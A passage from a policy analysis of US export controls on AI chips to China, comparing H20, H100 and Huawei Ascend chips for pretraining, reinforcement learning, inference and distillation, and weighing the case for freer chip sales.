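The size of the training run is a more serious limit. A run of 10^26 operations, thirty times as large as V3's, would take 100,000 H20s about six and a half months at 40% utilisation. The same number of H100s would finish it in a month. At 10^27 operations, the H20s would need more than five years, so the company would have to buy many more or abandon the run. All 1.3 million H20s that China had on order in 2025 could do about as much arithmetic as 195,000 H100s. By the Institute for Progress's figures, the largest AI cluster in the world at the time, xAI's Colossus in the United States, had 200,000 chips. The buyers could not have connected all their H20s to match it.

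The H20's low computing speed also slows research. The hours DeepSeek reported cover only the final training run. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to find out what works, and on H20s each of those experiments takes nearly seven times as long or requires nearly seven times as many chips. A developer can tolerate waiting a month for the final model, but waiting a week for every result that used to take a day is much worse. This delay is probably the best argument that selling only H20s would hold Chinese developers back.

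### Large models on reduced chips

Ant Group's paper describes an attempt to train a large model cheaply. The company's researchers trained Ling-Plus, which has 290 billion weights and uses 28.8 billion for each token, on 9 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. They spread the work over all five kinds of chip. Each trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on the H100-like chips and 5.08 million, or 20% less, on a system of lower-specification chips.

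Ant's own prices suggest that the H20 doesn't train models more cheaply than stronger chips, although people sometimes take this result as proof that weak chips do. If Ant's H20-like chips ran at the same utilisation as its H100-like ones, training on a trillion tokens with them would have cost nearly 9 million yuan. The saving more likely came from another of the unnamed chips, which does 370 trillion operations a second for only 7 yuan an hour. Ant doesn't say how much of the training each kind of chip did. The paper is weak evidence about the H20 in particular, though it is good evidence that a company can train a large model on whatever mixture of chips it can get.

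Using different kinds of chip introduced small rounding differences that built up over the training run and could change the result. Ant's engineers also had to deal with sudden jumps in the model's error, and they had to write or adapt a lot of software to move jobs between chips from different makers.

The Institute for Progress thinks Tencent probably used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than V3. The code Tencent released with the model mentions H20s. The institute estimates that training would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 H20s, the most that American rules allowed in one cluster, and concludes that Tencent's cluster was likely bigger. But Tencent's released instructions cover only fine-tuning, the short stage after pretraining, so they don't show which chips Tencent used for pretraining.

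### Huawei's chips did inference first

The H20 is slow at training, but it runs Nvidia's software, which nearly every AI developer knows. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C does several times as many operations a second as an H20, but fewer developers know its software. For a long time, Chinese companies other than Huawei used Ascend chips mainly for inference.

Huawei had trained large models on its own Ascend chips by early 2025. Its Pangu team used 8,192 of them to pretrain *Pangu Ultra* (2025) on 13.2 trillion tokens. The model has 135 billion weights and uses all of them for every token, so pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, more than three times V3's total. A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) described a second model, which the team trained on about 6,000 chips at 30% utilisation, close to what DeepSeek got from its H800s. The team says this model performs comparably to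 DeepSeek's R1.

DeepSeek had more trouble training on Huawei's Ascend chips. After R1 came out in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use them for its next model, R2. *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (insideHPC, 2025) quotes a Financial Times report that persistent technical problems during training delayed the release, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Huawei sent a team of engineers to help. Even with them on site, DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run on the chips, though it had more success using them for inference.

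Analysts blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software. All of these matter less in inference. If a chip fails during inference, the operator sends the user's question to another chip, whereas a failure during a training run may force thousands of other chips to stop and go back to the last saved copy of the weights. Huawei's own researchers had presumably got round such problems because they could rework the software underneath the model and had designed the Pangu models for the hardware from the start.

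Engineers can fix software, though, and they had fixed a lot of it by 2026. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 that April and said in its technical report that it had tested, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, its method of spreading the model over many chips (eHangzhou, *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break*, 2026). Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to Reuters reporting in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

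In June, a group that included Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute announced that it had further trained V4-Pro, the larger version, on Ascend 910Cs. The group updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's weights using at least 1,000 chips, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. With the standard open-source settings, useful arithmetic took up only 11.67% of the chips' capacity, according to the institute's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Communication between chips took 52% of the time. Much of the rest was spent on DeepSeek's unusual method of selecting which stored context to read, which left the arithmetic units mostly idle. The engineers raised utilisation to 34.22% by rearranging the work and rewriting the slowest routines, partly with the help of an AI agent.

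That is about the figure DeepSeek reached with V3 on H800s, though the models differ too much for an exact comparison. The job was small, with only 10,000 worked examples in its final stage, and aimed to make the model better at planning problems such as scheduling. It shows that a very large model can train on Ascends at a respectable speed for a while, but not that the chips can sustain a full pretraining run lasting months.

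Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, did the full training run for its *LongCat-2.0* model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators and no Nvidia hardware, TechRadar reported. The model, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, using about 10^25 operations, and says it never had to restart from an earlier point. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, the model scored 59.5%, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

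Meituan didn't name the chip's maker, as The Decoder pointed out, so nobody can look up its specifications, but its performance can be estimated from the training run. Meituan says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days", which must mean at least two million. Dividing 10^25 operations by two million days gives each chip an average of at most 58 trillion useful operations a second. An H20 at 40% utilisation performs 59 trillion. This estimate is crude because it ignores the extra arithmetic that long texts need, but it suggests that Meituan trained a competitive model on 50,000 chips that each did about as much useful work as an H20 would have.

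DeepSeek now appears ready to try again. It plans to train V5 on Ascend chips, which it has so far used mainly to run finished models, according to a Chinese press report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip. In October, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) predicted that DeepSeek would mostly be using Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. In their view, Huawei gets a leading developer to show that its chips work, and DeepSeek gets computing power that it can't otherwise buy.

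Inference is still ahead of training on Huawei's Ascend chips. At the start of December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The training run for V5 is still only planned, and the last such plan failed.

This history matters for American sales because the H20 never had Huawei's problem. A developer who buys H20s for inference can start training on them the same day, using software that already works, and the only drawback is that they are slow. In 2025, that made the H20 a more practical training chip for DeepSeek than an Ascend with several times its arithmetic throughput.

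### Chips that can only run a model

All the chips discussed so far can train a model, because they are programmable and can write to their memory as well as read it. A backward pass mostly uses the same kind of multiplication as inference, and a weight update writes new numbers over the old ones. The H20, AMD's MI308 and the H200, which BIS has licensed for China, are all chips of this kind.

A chip sold for inference can have much the same hardware as one sold for training. Amazon sells Inferentia2 for inference and Trainium for training, but Inferentia2 and the first Trainium use the same processor core and differ mainly in how many links they have to other chips. Huawei has split its Ascend 950 into two versions, one for reading prompts and one for both generating tokens and training. Combining the last two makes engineering sense because both benefit from fast memory and good links.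 That overlap complicates any plan to sell chips for generating tokens but not for training.

Some designs make training very impractical, though not physically impossible. The first chip from Groq, an American company, had no separate memory, only about 230 megabytes on the chip itself. That memory is extremely fast, and the design suits running a model split across many chips. In training, however, a developer typically stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including the weight itself, the slope of the error and running averages that smooth the updates. For a model of V3's size, with 671 billion weights, that is nearly 11 trillion bytes. Storing this much would fill the memory of about 112 H20s or about 47,000 of Groq's chips, before counting any data about the training text.

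The only chips that can't train a model at all are those with the model built in. In February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian start-up, introduced a chip with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, fixed in its circuits. The factory sets the weights when it makes the chip, so the owner can't load another model, and a backward pass would have nowhere to write its results. The chip has a little ordinary memory, which holds the conversation and can hold an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts how the model behaves. An owner could retrain the adapter on other hardware and load the new version, but the model's original eight billion weights would not change.

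A fixed-model chip, whose owner cannot change the weights, would separate inference from training more firmly than any licence condition, and nobody would have to inspect the data centre afterwards. American export rules have no category for such a chip, and none of their thresholds depends on whether the owner can change the weights. A very fast fixed-model chip could therefore need a licence when a slower chip that can train does not.

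A chip with one model's weights built in would also be hard to sell. The buyer could run only that model, and a model can be out of date within months. At eight billion weights a chip, a single copy of a model as large as V4-Pro would need 200 chips. Chinese companies would presumably want a Chinese model, so an American manufacturer would have to build DeepSeek's or Alibaba's weights into its chips, and Congress would probably object. Even these chips would be of some use in training, because they could quickly generate large amounts of text for a developer to train a different model on.

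## How much of building a reasoning model is itself inference?

Developers turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), and most of the chip time in RL usually goes to generating text with fixed weights. This is inference, and chips like the H20 do much of it well. Chinese researchers have run it on H20s while reserving stronger chips for updating the weights. Pretraining still needs training hardware throughout, so how much such chips help depends on how a developer divides its computing between pretraining and RL.

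### One step of reinforcement learning

The earlier example was a model with one weight, w, which finishes "the cat sat on the" with "mat" or "moon". In pretraining, its developer supplied the right word, but in RL the developer supplies only a way to score what the model writes, such as a program that gives one point for "mat" and none for "moon".

Suppose the model makes eight attempts with w at 0 and writes "mat" and "moon" four times each. The average score is 0.5, so each "mat" scores 0.5 above average and each "moon" 0.5 below. The developer multiplies each difference by the slope of that attempt's log-probability, which measures how much more likely the attempt becomes when w rises slightly. The slope is 0.5 for "mat" and −0.5 for "moon", so all eight products are 0.25. With a step size of 1, w rises by their average to 0.25, and the probability of "mat" goes from 50% to 56%.

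When the developer supplied the right word, one example raised the probability to 62%. Here eight attempts raised it about half as much, because a score carries less information than an answer. But RL works on problems where nobody has written a good answer, as long as a program can check one. Examples include maths problems with a known result and software that has to pass a set of tests.

A popular method called GRPO works by comparing a model's attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt, or rollout, may be thousands of tokens long, and a developer collects hundreds of rollouts for each step. The table breaks down one step for a model that uses N weights per token.

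| Part of the step | Kind of computing | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the prompts | hardly any | – |
| Generate the rollouts | inference | 2N |
| Score them | an ordinary program, or inference by a second model acting as judge | varies |
| Recompute the probabilities | forward pass with fixed weights | 2N |
| Compute the slopes | training (forward and backward pass) | 6N |
| Update the weights | training | very few |
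| Send the new weights to the generating chips | data transfer | none |

The software that generates text quickly and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities for the same words. *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (2026) explains that developers correct for this by running the finished rollouts through the training software once more. Not every system does this. The extra step changes no weights, but it processes whole texts at once, so it needs fast arithmetic and suits an H100 better than an H20.

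### What a step costs

If we ignore the recomputation for now, generating each token takes 2N operations and learning from it takes 6N. If the developer uses each rollout once, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic, so by that measure RL is mostly training.

Measured in chip time instead, generation takes the larger share, because chips generate text at a small fraction of their top speed. Suppose they run at 5% of top speed when generating text and 40% when updating the model. If a chip's top speed is F operations a second, generating a token takes 2N/(0.05F), or 40N/F, seconds, and updating the model on it takes 6N/(0.4F), or 15N/F, seconds. Generation then takes 40 of every 55 seconds, or 73% of chip time.

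In general, generation's share of chip time is 1/(1 + 3ku/v), where u is utilisation during generation, v is utilisation during updates and k is the average number of times the developer uses each rollout. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 40% utilisation, each rollout used once | 25% | 73% |
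| Generation at 10% utilisation | 25% | 57% |
| Generation at 2.5% utilisation | 25% | 84% |
| Half the rollouts discarded | 40% | 84% |
| Three quarters of the rollouts discarded | 57% | 91% |
| Each rollout used four times | 8% | 40% |

Developers discard rollouts for several reasons. If all eight attempts had come out as "mat", none would have been better than average, so every product would have been zero and w would not have changed. Rollouts are wasted in the same way when a prompt is too easy or too hard for the model, and some methods drop these groups and generate more. Some systems also abandon a rollout when the weights that produced it are too far out of date, or start more rollouts than they need and keep the ones that finish first.

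Longer reasoning means more text to generate, and it also slows the rate at which chips generate it. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that generation time grows faster than update time as texts get longer. Longer unfinished texts take up more memory, so a chip can work on fewer of them at once and its utilisation drops. Lengths also vary, so near the end of a training step many chips are nearly idle while a few very long texts finish.

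Reusing rollouts lowers generation's share of chip time. Each extra pass over the same text adds 6N operations per token and no generation, and with four passes, updates take most of the chip time. Developers can reuse rollouts only to a limited extent, because each update moves the model further from the version that generated the text. If the developer recomputes the probabilities at 40% utilisation, generation's share in the first row falls from 73% to 67%, but forward passes with fixed weights still take three quarters of the chip time.

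### Measured shares

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports timings of real steps from training a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to fix software bugs on 32 H800s. An average step took 366 seconds. Generation took 54% of that time, updates 23%, and setting up the isolated copies of the software that the model worked on 15%. Generation made up 70% of the time spent on generation and updates combined, close to the 73% in the illustration.

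The researchers drew a different lesson, saying their timings contradict the common assumption that generation takes up the great majority of each step, since nearly half the step went to other work. In steps where the software environments failed, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and setting up environments took 78% of the rollout phase. That setup runs mostly on ordinary processors, which no AI chip rule covers. Those processors can delay the whole job when a model is learning to act as an agent, using tools over many turns.

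Other evidence comes from how developers divide their chips. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a run with a 14-billion-weight model on maths problems. Gao and colleagues report how chips were divided in their own tests and in a large production job.

| Run | Chips generating | Chips updating | Generating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OrchestrRL*, 14 billion weights | 40 | 32 | 56% |
| *RollArt* tests, 8 to 32 billion weights | 96 | 32 | 75% |
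| *RollArt* production job, hundreds of billions of weights | five for each updating chip | – | 83% |

The production job is the most informative because Alibaba ran it on more than 3,000 chips for a week to train a model for Qoder, its coding product. Five chips generated rollouts for every chip that updated the model, but the updating chips still spent up to 62% of a step waiting for rollouts. Part of the wait was for the longest response in each step, which was at least five times the average length.

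The way chips are allocated doesn't exactly measure how the work is divided, since some chips are always idle. *RolloutPipe* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every rollout must come from the newest weights, so the chips that update the weights sit idle until the last rollout is finished. Most large systems accept rollouts from slightly older weights so that both groups of chips can work at the same time. Zhong and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model this way, with rollouts one step out of date, and its scores rose almost exactly as they did without the delay.

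A reasonable estimate is that inference makes up roughly 55% to 85% of building a reasoning model today, based on a handful of runs whose details researchers have published. The largest American developers have published nothing comparable, and their share may be higher or lower.

### Generating on H20s, updating on stronger chips

At 5% utilisation, an H100 or H800 performs about 49 trillion useful operations a second. An H20 can perform up to 148 trillion and has faster memory, so in principle it could generate the same rollouts just as quickly.

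Zhong and colleagues, at Peking University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, tested the idea in 2025. They kept the updates for a 7-billion-weight model on a cluster of H800s and moved generation to 32 H20s in a different data centre. This setup processed 23–31% more rollouts per unit of hardware cost than using H800s for everything. The gain was financial and depended on the prices they used, which put an H20 server at about 35% of the price of an H800 server. The model was also small. Still, this is a working example of a company getting more training out of its restricted chips by adding chips that the United States allowed because it considered them unsuitable for training.

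Gao and colleagues found that the H20's advantage depends on the task. They compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On maths tasks, where the model writes a long chain of reasoning in a few turns, the H20s finished their rollouts in 49–79% of the time the H800s took. On a game that can take up to 100 turns, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. Each turn adds new text for the model to process, which is slower on the H20s because they have less computing power.

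By those figures, each H20 did 42–68% as much work as an H800 on the maths tasks. On the game, each H800 did up to 5.7 times as much work as an H20, a gap nearly as large as the difference in their arithmetic speed.

Gao and colleagues compared three sets of generating chips with about the same total cost on a mixture of tasks. Steps took longest with 208 H20s. They were shorter with 72 H800s, and shorter again, by a factor of 1.12 to 1.37, with 64 H800s plus 24 H20s. Agent tasks have become a larger part of RL since 2024, so an H20 is probably less useful for RL now than when reasoning meant long answers to maths problems. Developers can recover part of the lost usefulness by using H800s to read the input and H20s to write the output, but that gained Gao and colleagues only 3–5% with one model and 11–21% with another.

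For tasks that consist mostly of generating text, the effect on a Chinese company could be large. Suppose it has 1,000 H800s and uses them only for RL, with 73% of their time going to generation. If it buys H20s and moves all the generation to them, the H800s can spend all their time on updates. At the speeds measured on the maths tasks, it would need about 3,900 to 6,300 H20s to generate enough text to keep the H800s busy. Its RL capacity would then equal that of 3,700 H800s working alone. Chinese companies bought H800s legally until late 2023, so some are in this position.

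A company with only H20s could do RL too. *StaleFlow* (2026) reports training a 7-billion-weight maths model on 64 of them. Suppose a job takes 55 hours on H800s, 40 for generation and 15 for updates. On the same number of H20s, the updates would take about 100 hours and the generation 59 to 95 hours at the measured speeds. The whole job would take about three to three and a half times as long, whereas pretraining takes nearly seven times as long. This estimate assumes that the H20s' memory and links can keep up with a large model, which nobody has shown publicly at the scale of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's biggest models.

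### Rollouts from far away

In pretraining, all the chips have to combine their updates, but in RL only the chips that update the model do. The chips that generate text work separately. They receive a copy of the weights from time to time and send back the text.

The text is tiny, and the largest exchange between the model and its environment in Gao and colleagues' tests was 2.7 megabytes. The weights are much bigger, but they are sent only once per step and in one direction. Over a link of 80 gigabits a second between two data centres, Zhong and colleagues put the time to send a model of 72 billion weights at under 10 seconds, less than 2% of a step. At two bytes a weight it should take about 14 seconds, so they presumably sent a more compact copy. Gao and colleagues needed 157 seconds to move a 32-billion-weight model over an ordinary network from the updating chips to the generating ones.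 They did most of this while the chips were generating, so the transfer delayed each step by less than 10 seconds.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) took this furthest, training a reasoning model by RL with contributors around the world. They generated rollouts at their own pace on whatever hardware they had, including consumer graphics cards. Because anyone could contribute, other machines checked that the rollouts were genuine. A separate group of training machines then updated the weights and sent them back to the contributors. Generating rollouts used most of the compute.

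At the time this was an experiment in doing without a big data centre, but by September 2026 developers had a different reason. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes RL jobs that need more chips than a single cluster can provide, so developers combine several clusters with different kinds of accelerator. Some accelerators handle short texts better and others handle long ones better, so the system moves unfinished rollouts to the kind suited to their length.

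Limits on a cluster's size or cable speed therefore constrain the updates but barely affect rollouts. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors require slow cables, but a cluster that used them could still generate rollouts continuously.

Of the chips discussed so far, only those with a model built into their circuits would be hard to use for RL, because they couldn't take the new weights after the first update. An owner could still use RL to train an adapter for such a chip, but that changes the model much less than updating all its weights.

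### Text that models write for other models

RL uses each rollout to improve the model that wrote it, or a slightly later version. Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. A model might rewrite web pages as clear explanations, invent exercises and solve them, or translate a program into another language. Software or a second model throws out the bad examples, and the rest goes into pretraining or later training stages.

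All of this is inference, and an H20 is good at generating tokens. In the earlier example, a server with eight H20s generated at most 9,700 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model. At that speed, a thousand H20s would need at least ten days, and perhaps a month in practice, to generate a trillion tokens, about a fifteenth as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the progress in pretraining is due to synthetic data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But the datasets also improved through wider collection and better filtering, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain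 came from text that models wrote. Its largest runs also used only 10^19 operations, a few hundred thousand times fewer than V3.

Distillation is more direct. A strong model, the teacher, answers many questions, and a weaker one, the student, trains on the answers. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, which it had made by training Alibaba and Meta models on about 800,000 examples collected largely with R1. This training made them much better at maths and programming without any RL of their own.

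This takes little compute. If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens, R1 would have needed about 3 × 10^20 operations to write them, and a student model with 32 billion weights would have needed 8 × 10^20 to train on them once. The total is about a tenth of 10^22 operations, the threshold below which the draft treaty doesn't restrict training runs. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation to get round a compute threshold.

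A distilled model rarely outperforms its teacher, so someone must have trained a strong teacher first. That can be another company, even one in another country. If the teacher is a foreign model available over the internet, the distilling company needs no chips of its own to generate the text, so selling it inference chips makes no difference to this method.

### Pretraining has started to improve faster

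RL has to start from a pretrained model. If the model never produces a correct answer, every attempt gets the same score and it has nothing to learn from. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and the later stages as giving it access to that knowledge. If this is right, a country that can't pretrain strong models will eventually have nothing left for RL to improve.

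OpenAI's chief scientist makes a stronger version of the argument. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the other methods are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. In support, he published how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, the average error per token, calculated like the 0.69 of the "mat" and "moon" model, and lower is better. OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The models therefore typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

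Most of the improvement came in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with a curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, showing that its models' error has also fallen over time. He points out that the measure does not depend on RL.

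OpenAI's data also show that a company can achieve a lot without better pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining error, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to RL.

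It is hard to say exactly how much of building a reasoning model is inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to improve faster around when reasoning models appeared. But developers started using more RL, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months. One of the paper's four measures, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

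There are doubts about the 2026 figures too. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though he notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the LessWrong forum, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the change of pace. In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, then solved the problem and caught up quickly, using better methods accumulated in the meantime and computing power it already had.

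If gw is right, access to large training clusters contributed to the gain, and the case for restricting such clusters is stronger than it looked in 2025. If the gain came mainly from better methods, a limit on training compute would have less effect. OpenAI's chart doesn't show which explanation is right, because it plots the error by date. Raschka would like to see the error plotted against training compute instead.

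DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the group in Shenzhen could train V4-Pro further on Huawei chips without having pretrained it. As long as some developer keeps publishing strong pretrained models, other companies in China can do RL on them without a large training cluster. An export policy that slowed DeepSeek's pretraining would also slow all of these companies, though with a delay.

### The share of the whole job

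DeepSeek's R1 needed very little RL by current standards. The company reported about 147,000 H800-hours for all the work of turning V3's pretrained model into R1, compared with 2,788,000 for V3. Even if generation took 73% of the R1 hours, it was under 4% of the combined total. In early 2025, a rule that restricted only training would therefore have covered nearly all the computing used to build one of the world's best reasoning models.

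Six months later, xAI said it had used about as much computing for RL on Grok 4 as for pretraining. If xAI was measuring chip time, generation would have been around 36% of the total. If a developer spent three times as much chip time on RL as on pretraining, generation's share would be 55%. Few developers publish the ratio, so it is unclear which share is closer to normal practice at the end of 2026. Recent gains in pretraining may have moved some developers back towards it.

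The ratio also determines how much a company loses by having only H20s. If chip time is split equally between pretraining and RL, the whole job would take about five times as long as on the same number of H800s. If RL takes three quarters of the chip time, the job would take about four times as long. These figures use the speeds for maths tasks, so the slowdown would be larger for agents. Adding a few thousand stronger chips for the updates would greatly reduce the slowdown in RL but barely reduce it in pretraining.

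The distinction between training and inference still holds for pretraining, where the weights change throughout and the chips have to work together. RL involves both, and the part that counts as inference usually takes more of the chip time. Restricting training compute hardly limits distillation, because so little of the work is training.

Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of RL instead. The same incentive would apply to Chinese companies that could buy inference chips freely but not training chips. A treaty that limits training runs would have to specify whether rollouts count towards the total. If it counted only the operations that change weights, it would miss a quarter of the arithmetic in RL when developers use every rollout once, and more than half when they discard three out of four.

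## What would each side gain or lose from freer sales of inference chips?

Chinese companies would gain the capacity to serve more users, run more agents and use more computing on each hard question. American chipmakers would gain revenue, though China brought in only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the autumn of 2026. The disagreement over the sales is mostly about whether the chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. At the end of 2026 most would add to them, because Huawei can't get enough fast memory to meet existing demand.

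### What inference capacity buys

In an earlier example, a server with eight H20s used a 70-billion-weight model to hold 232 conversations at once, writing about 42 tokens a second in each. A company with 10,000 H20s could fill 1,250 such servers and hold up to 290,000 conversations at once. It could use this capacity to serve that many customers, run that many agents around the clock, or make a thousand attempts at each of 290 hard problems.

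Test-time compute is the computing a model spends on one question. A developer can increase it by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning or make many attempts. The table shows the gains from extra attempts in tests where the model's weights stayed the same.

| Model | Test | Less computing | More computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | AIME 2024, a school maths contest | one attempt: 74% | vote among 64 attempts: 83% |
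| OpenAI's o1 | AIME 2024 | one attempt: 74% | 1,000 attempts, ranked by a scoring model: 93% |
| OpenAI's o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles | 6 attempts: 75.7% | 1,024 attempts: 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite, real software bugs | one attempt: 15.9% | any of 250 attempts: 56% |

OpenAI published the o1 figures in September 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, measured o3 that December. The 1,024 attempts used 172 times as much computing as the six and cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. On average, each doubling of the computing added about 1.6 percentage points to the score.

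The price of reaching a given score falls quickly. In December 2025 the foundation recorded a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at under $12 a puzzle. A year earlier, the higher of o3's scores had cost an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. A fixed stock of inference chips therefore becomes more useful as models improve, but only after someone has trained the better models.

Whether the gains from extra attempts flatten depends on whether there is a way to recognise a right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, and with a hundred attempts it is over 99%. In programming, a set of tests can pick out the attempt that works. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the source of the DeepSeek-Coder result, counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. Where no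 such check existed, it picked the most common answer or used a second model to rank the attempts, and both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. The first method fails if the model's most common answer is wrong.

Extra inference chips are most useful for work that a program can check, such as writing software, proving theorems and looking for security flaws. They are less useful for questions of judgement, because a company might generate a thousand answers and be unable to tell which is best.

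Somala thinks inference capacity could matter most in automated AI research, where agents propose training methods, test them and build on the results. More chips mean more agents, and he argues that even a small lead could compound. But many of the agents' experiments are training runs, which need the chips that the United States would still withhold. If experiments take up half of a project's time, agents that did everything else instantly would halve that time. That would be a big gain, but adding more agents could not increase it.

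Ordinary use may matter more to Beijing. Rhodium Group points to the government's "AI+" programmes, which promote AI in practically every industry, and its support for robots and self-driving vehicles. All of these need a lot of computing power to run finished models, particularly reasoning models.

The Chinese military would benefit too. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that nearly three quarters of the organisations winning several AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army were civilian firms with no self-reported state ownership. A ban on military buyers does little if the armed forces can use whatever their contractors run. Many military uses probably need far fewer chips than a big internet company does, so whether the United States sells China a hundred thousand chips or a million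 may make little difference to the military.

### The case for selling, and the replies

Nvidia would make money from freer sales. It first expected the April 2025 ban on the H20 to cost it $5.5 billion. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued that such controls push American firms out of the global market and make room for Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

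The usual reply is that Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued in 2025 that manufacturing capacity, rather than demand, limited the company's sales, so every chip built for China displaced one for another customer. CNAS makes the same point about the H200, which shares a manufacturing process and packaging with Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. TSMC, which makes both, had said its most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix, the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory, had sold its output through 2026.

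Nvidia's accounts mostly support that reply. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, of which only $2.4 billion came from licensed sales to China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) that H200 sales to China in the previous quarter were less than 1% of $89 billion. The government's 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion would have raised at most $600 million.

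But the reply is weaker for chips that already exist. Nobody outside China wanted the H20, so Nvidia had to write off its stock when the ban came. According to IFP, Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock in early 2026, when American buyers had largely moved to newer models. Selling those to China would have taken few chips from other buyers. Nvidia then made about 250,000 more before it reportedly stopped in March to wait for Beijing, and other buyers might have used that production capacity.

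The Trump administration has put more emphasis on keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and switching to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes a lot of work. If Chinese companies can keep buying Nvidia chips, they have less reason to switch, and fewer developers will help improve Huawei's software.

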